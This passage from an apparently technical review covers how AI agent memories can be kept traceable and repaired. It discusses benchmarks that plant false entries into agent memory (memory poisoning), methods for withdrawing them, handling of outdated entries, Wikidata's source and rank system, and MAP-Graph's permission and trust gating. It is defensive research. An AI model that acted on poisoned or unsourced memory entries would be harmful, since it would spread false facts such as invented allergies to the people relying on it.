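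Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person decides correctly, so they count interruptions but not mistakes. Each decision matters more when the person endorses a whole document. A clinician who endorses a ten-page referral letter for its test result also endorses an old, untested allergy on page seven. Motwani's software has the person decide on one value at a time and then stores the answer, which seems a better fit for a medical record.

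Sharing endorsements is another way to reduce the burden. *PerMIT* (2026) lets members of a community reuse one another's endorsements of exactly the same content, but warns that the shared memory may still contain inaccurate claims. Reuse would also spread the effect of any careless endorsement.

### Withdrawing a source and what came from it

Some false entries will get past any gate, so a record also needs a way to remove them. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted entry. With labels, none of the planted entries that the model had saved remained in memory, but 67–93% remained without labels because the model's notes did not record where they came from.

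Motwani did not count the genuine facts that disappeared along with the planted ones. Some probably did, because the labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact that the agent noted in the same session as a planted one would share its source and disappear with it.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, put false content into an agent's memory and then gave the agent a general request to clean it up. They counted a repair as successful only if the false content was gone and every required good entry kept its meaning. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory product and model, repairs succeeded in 56.1% of the cases where the false content had taken hold. Changing only the memory product shifted the success rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

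A program that follows recorded links can be more selective. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a method that starts after someone has identified the faulty entry:

1. Trace everything that depends on the faulty entry.
2. Keep any result that also has support from elsewhere.
3. Delete the faulty entry, and quarantine unsupported memories that still contain its specific facts.
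4. Repeat only the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer.

This method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also preserved every good memory. However, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the language model's broader repairs.

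The second step is deliberately lenient and keeps a result if one sound source supports any part of it. A summary that listed asthma and a penicillin allergy could be kept after the allergy was withdrawn, because the asthma still had a source. Storing each claim separately would avoid this.

Rules inside the record also cannot repair everything. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system that quarantines summaries when someone revokes a belief they relied on, can repair only the derivations it recorded. It logs irreversible actions but cannot undo them. If a hospital has already sent a false allergy entry to a pharmacy, withdrawing the entry at the hospital does not correct the pharmacy's copy.

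### Genuine sources and outdated entries

An entry with a genuine source can also go out of date, as Kwon found with a role that Alice had since lost. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang and colleagues tested an agent that remembers which software has passed a safety check. Errors from outdated entries became more likely the further an item was from the dependency that had failed. When the memory stored separate facts, the agent published 55% of the unsafe items one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away.

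When a result fails, Tether, a system for tracking dependencies, marks the results that depend on it as unsettled rather than false, so the agent checks them again. Tether needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything every time. Withdrawing all earlier results after any failure was equally safe for the dependent results but required 32% more checks than Tether.

The savings depend on complete links. In a harder test, where users stated some of the dependencies in separate conversations, Tether's agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. If an agent's links are incomplete and even one such error is unacceptable, Wang and colleagues advise that it keep verifying everything.

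*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a memory's source and its date as separate questions. In the tests, one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns with its old memories. TRACE checks whether each memory has a recorded source, is still current and applies to the task, and whether the agent may use it.

A later event can make an entry obsolete without referring to it. For example, a new test result can show that a drug dose chosen for a patient's kidney function last year is now wrong, even though nobody has withdrawn the prescription. On a benchmark of such cases, TRACE scored 18.5–27.5 percentage points higher than the best of five simpler policies, depending on the model, but used about 2.3 times as much text as the leaner policies. CUPMem, which works out these consequences when it stores new information, scored 80.6% on a subset,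 against TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as much text as TRACE.

In a test based on conflicting group discussions, TRACE kept 93–98% of the valid information and rejected 98–99% of the invalid information. Starting with an empty memory kept none of either, yet it led to slightly more accurate final answers than TRACE with two of the three models, so better memory did not always improve the work. TRACE also brought no consistent gain where the data stated explicitly which entry replaced which. An ordinary program can handle those cases if the record links every correction to the entry it replaces.

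## Wikidata, a public database that keeps rival claims with their sources

Wikidata is a free database that volunteers and their programs write together. It often keeps a wrong value next to the correction instead of deleting it, and it mostly stores doubtful claims with their sources and leaves readers to judge them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, launched it in 2012. Wikidata supplies data to Wikipedia's summary boxes, Google's Knowledge Graph and voice assistants such as Siri, according to *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021). This record of truth therefore has far more readers than a hospital chart. By 2024 it held about 1.5 billion statements (*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, 2024).

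### Statements, references and ranks

A statement consists of an item (the painter Diego Velázquez), a property ("date of birth") and a value (the date). Editors can add qualifiers, such as the year a population figure applies to, and references, which identify sources. A reference is a separate object that several statements can share. In an example from Amaral and colleagues, one reference to a Spanish biographical dictionary supports both Velázquez's date of birth and his date of death. A program can therefore detect that both dates come from the same book, which is the kind of link that is lost when hospital notes are copied.

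Under Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy, the database records the figure that a particular source gives for Germany's population, but does not establish what the population is. Wikidata therefore accepts contradictory values for one property if each has a source and suitable qualifiers. Editors use ranks to mark the best value.

| Rank | Meaning | Use in ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | The most current value, or the one that best represents consensus | Always |
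| Normal (the default) | No judgement on accuracy | Only if no value is preferred |
| Deprecated | Known to be wrong, though people once believed it | Never, unless the query requests it |

Wikidata's help page on ranking separates ranks from references because even a reputable source can be wrong. A reference shows where a value came from, and a rank shows which value the editors consider most correct. A value that was true in the past, such as a former mayor, gets an end date rather than a deprecated rank. An end date would also have suited Alice's lost admin role in Kwon's tests. Deprecated values need sources too, according to Wikidata's help page on deprecation. Like refuted allergies in FHIR, they stay visible so that nobody adds them again.

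### Citing a source and noting an import

Editors cite a publication with the property "stated in" and a web page with "reference URL". Bots that copy data from Wikipedia instead use "imported from Wikimedia project". According to Wikidata's help page on sources, a statement whose only reference is an import note does not count as sourced, and editors should replace the note with an actual source, such as a book that the Wikipedia article cites.

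A bot can thus attach a reference to everything it writes without sourcing any of it. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a site where developers track their work, one commenter on a planned import notes that every statement from a bot account needs a source, and proposes "imported from: Wikipedia" as the default until someone finds a better reference.

An import note records how a claim arrived, while "stated in" records what supports it. Wallat and colleagues drew a similar distinction between faithful and correct citations. An editor who replaces the note with a book gives the claim better support but removes from the reference the record of how it arrived. If the Wikipedia article misrepresented the book, the new citation would attribute the mistake to the book. A medical record would do better to keep both, for example "copied from last year's discharge summary" and "stated in the allergy clinic's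 report".

### How bots get permission

Bots make most of the edits on Wikidata. Their share was 88% in a 2014 study cited in *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). A bot's operator must publicly request permission for each task. The request describes the task and the data it will import, and links to the code. Operators often have to make 50 to 250 test edits. Other editors discuss whether the task is useful and the bot works, and if they agree, an official marks the account as an approved bot. A substantially different task needs a new request.

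Farda-Sarbas and colleagues examined 681 requests for bot permissions from 2012 to 2018, of which the community approved 600 (88%). Most of the 81 failures had little to do with sources. In 35 cases the operator stopped responding, and in 14 the operator withdrew. Editors did question the database behind Phenobot, a bot meant to correct species names, and wanted more reliable information. But they approved at least 85 of 109 requests that relied on a local file or had no clear source, although some of these bots only moved pages. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust in particular operators.

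Permission therefore depends mainly on the task and the operator. The source is one topic discussed before the bot starts work, but the process includes no check of the source behind each later edit. Bots also do little sourcing. Of the approved requests, 161 were to add claims and nine to add references.

One failed request was for ImplicatorBot, which would have added facts inferred from existing ones. For example, if a mother's entry listed a daughter, the bot would have added the mother to the daughter's entry. Editors wanted the task done, but they worried about vandalism and about the extra work if the definition of a property changed. The operator gave up after 21 people had joined the discussion.

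Wikidata does not appear to have a separate rule for edits made with language models. An agent that edits automatically would presumably need the same permission as any other bot, while a person who enters a model's suggestions by hand would not. English Wikipedia is stricter. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a March 2026 guideline bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content.

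The English Wikipedia guideline bars a whole class of sources, even when a particular sentence has good evidence behind it. But it covers only one edition of Wikipedia, and Wikidata's bots have imported from 43 editions. A bot could copy a model's unsupported claim from an edition with looser rules, and the bot's import note would not show that a model wrote the claim.

### How good the references are

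Amaral and colleagues report that only 60% of Wikidata's references link directly to an outside source. The other 40% point to something inside Wikidata, such as an item for a book or an identifier in another database. An earlier study by Piscopo and colleagues (2017), which covered only English-language references with direct links, found that bots drew on a narrower range of outside sources than people did.

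Amaral and colleagues evaluated both kinds of reference in several languages. They had online workers check whether each source supported its claim and how easy the information was to find. The workers also identified the type of publisher, and the researchers used Wikipedia's rules to decide which types were authoritative. They concluded that the references were very relevant, authoritative, and fairly easy or very easy to access, with some variation between languages and types of reference.

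This is encouraging, but the study covered only statements that had references. A Wikidata policy under which unsourced statements could be removed is still only a proposal, and Amaral and colleagues describe enforcement of the sourcing guidelines as patchy. Their standard for an authoritative source is also too weak for medicine. They count a source as reliable if it is unlikely to mislead on purpose, so an honest patient who misremembers a childhood rash would qualify.

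People can't check a database of this size by hand, as *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Amaral and colleagues trained models on the workers' judgements. The models use the source's web address and the kind of claim, but not the source's contents. This avoids having to handle many file formats, and the researchers found the models reliable enough to assist with quality checks. But such a model can learn only which kinds of source usually suit which kinds of claim, so it would rate an allergy clinic's positive and negative reports the same.

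*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* describes a method in which a language model checks statements against documents. When a statement lacks a required reference, the program searches the web for support. In another use, it uses the sources that related Wikipedia articles cite. The second approach seems safer because many sites reuse Wikidata, so a web page that appears to confirm a claim may have copied it from there.

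### Reading a value without its source

Wikidata's query service stores each statement in two forms. The short form has only the best-ranked value. The full form also has the rank, qualifiers and references, but a program has to request them. The table shows what would happen if a hospital stored penicillin allergies this way.

| Evidence in the chart | Short form | What the full form adds |
|---|---|---|
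| The patient's remark | Penicillin | A reference to the visit transcript |
| The agent's inference | Penicillin | A reference to old prescriptions |
| The clinic's positive report | Penicillin | A reference to the report |
| The patient's remark, deprecated after a negative test | Nothing | The remark, its rank and, if recorded, the reason |

Pharmacy software that read the short form would treat the first three patients alike and could block a prescription because of the agent's guess. Ranks do not help here, because they compare rival values, and Wikidata's editors leave a lone value at the normal rank. FHIR's verification status, by contrast, applies to each entry on its own. The empty result in the last row is correct, but it looks the same as the result for a patient nobody has asked about allergies.

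The approach does keep the patient's remark, which a gate that refused weak claims would lose. If a later test result contradicts the remark, both appear side by side. A hospital could keep these advantages and protect simple programs by adding a rank for unconfirmed claims and leaving claims with that rank out of the short form. These claims would in effect be provisional entries. The deprecated rank would not work for this because it marks a claim as wrong.

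The hospital would then need stricter permissions for changing ranks than for changing claims, since an agent that could change ranks could raise the rank of its own guesses. On Wikidata, only one of the approved bot requests that Farda-Sarbas and colleagues classified was to change ranks.

### Hard permissions and graded trust in MAP-Graph

A shared memory can also weigh each claim before any reader sees it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, built one for groups of agents that work on the same task. It accepts almost any text the agents write, records what each entry came from, and applies its rules when an agent reads or acts:

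1. Remove every entry that the requesting agent has no permission to read.
2. Multiply each remaining entry's relevance to the query by a trust score, and return the top five.
3. When an agent proposes an action, check the entries that support it against a minimum that rises with the risk.

Permission is a hard rule because a high relevance score could outweigh a penalty. If the system only multiplied a forbidden entry's score by 0.2, a forbidden entry with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.18 and rank above a permitted one with a relevance of 0.15. Once the agent had read the forbidden entry, no later check could undo that. Trust is not a hard rule, because a cut-off would discard weak evidence that is still useful, such as the patient's remark.

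MAP-Graph's permissions control reading, but the same argument applies to writing. If a hospital decides that no inferred allergy may be recorded as confirmed without a clinician's approval, the write gate should enforce that rule even when the claim has a high trust score. The score can still help decide which claims the clinician sees first.

The trust score starts from the score of the least trusted source in an entry's lineage. The system multiplies it by 0.25 if any source is untrusted, by 0.45 if any is private and by 0.15 if any is revoked. Each rewrite also lowers the score a little, whereas the simple trust levels in provenance polynomials do not fall with rewriting. The system also gives a small bonus for highly trusted sources and applies a factor for the writer's reliability, normally 0.95. The table applies these rules to the allergy claim, using illustrative source scores of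 1 for the clinic and 0.5 for the patient.

| Entry | Trust score | Enough for an answer (0.30) | Enough for an ordinary action (0.60) | Enough for a high-risk action (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's report | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The patient's remark | 0.48 | Yes | No | No |
| An agent's note with no recorded source | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows are sensible. The third is a flaw, because the system gives an entry with no recorded source a default source score of 0.80, so an invented allergy could count for more than the patient's own words. The last check also has a gap, because it compares only the most trusted supporting entry with the minimum. A reliable record of the patient's address could let through an action that depends on a weak allergy claim. A separate rule blocks high-risk actions if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked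 source, but it helps only if someone has marked the source correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 invented tasks in office work, software engineering and research, many of which contained false, private or withdrawn information. They also removed parts of the system one at a time, and built a simpler version that read only each entry's labels and did not trace its lineage.

| Version | Decisions exactly right | Tasks with an unsafe action | Forbidden reads that succeeded |
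|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |
| No permission rule | 78.6% | 0.04% | 100% |
| No trust scores | 56.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| No check before actions | 42.6% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Labels on single entries only | 46.4% | 20.8% | 43.1% |

Without the permission rule, the system made better decisions and took fewer unsafe actions, but agents read every forbidden entry they tried to. Wang and colleagues explain that the forbidden entries gave the agents useful context, and the check before actions still stopped most misuse. A test that measured only the final decisions would have made removing the rule look like an improvement.

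The full system also allowed 90.2% of the harmless tasks, so it wasn't safe just because it refused everything. Most of its 737 wrong decisions were cautious, such as hiding part of an entry when it should have blocked the action. All 41 unsafe actions occurred in tasks that tested whether the system required stronger evidence for riskier actions.

The benchmark supplied the source labels, so the results do not show how well the system would work with missing or mistaken ones. Wang and colleagues ran each version once, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and cleared the memory after every task. They also tried two other small models on a subset of 540 tasks. With both, the full system made exactly the right decision most often and took the fewest unsafe actions. With GLM-4-9B, however, the version that read only single labels scored slightly higher (88.9% against 86.3%) on a looser measure that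 accepts any safe response to a forbidden action.
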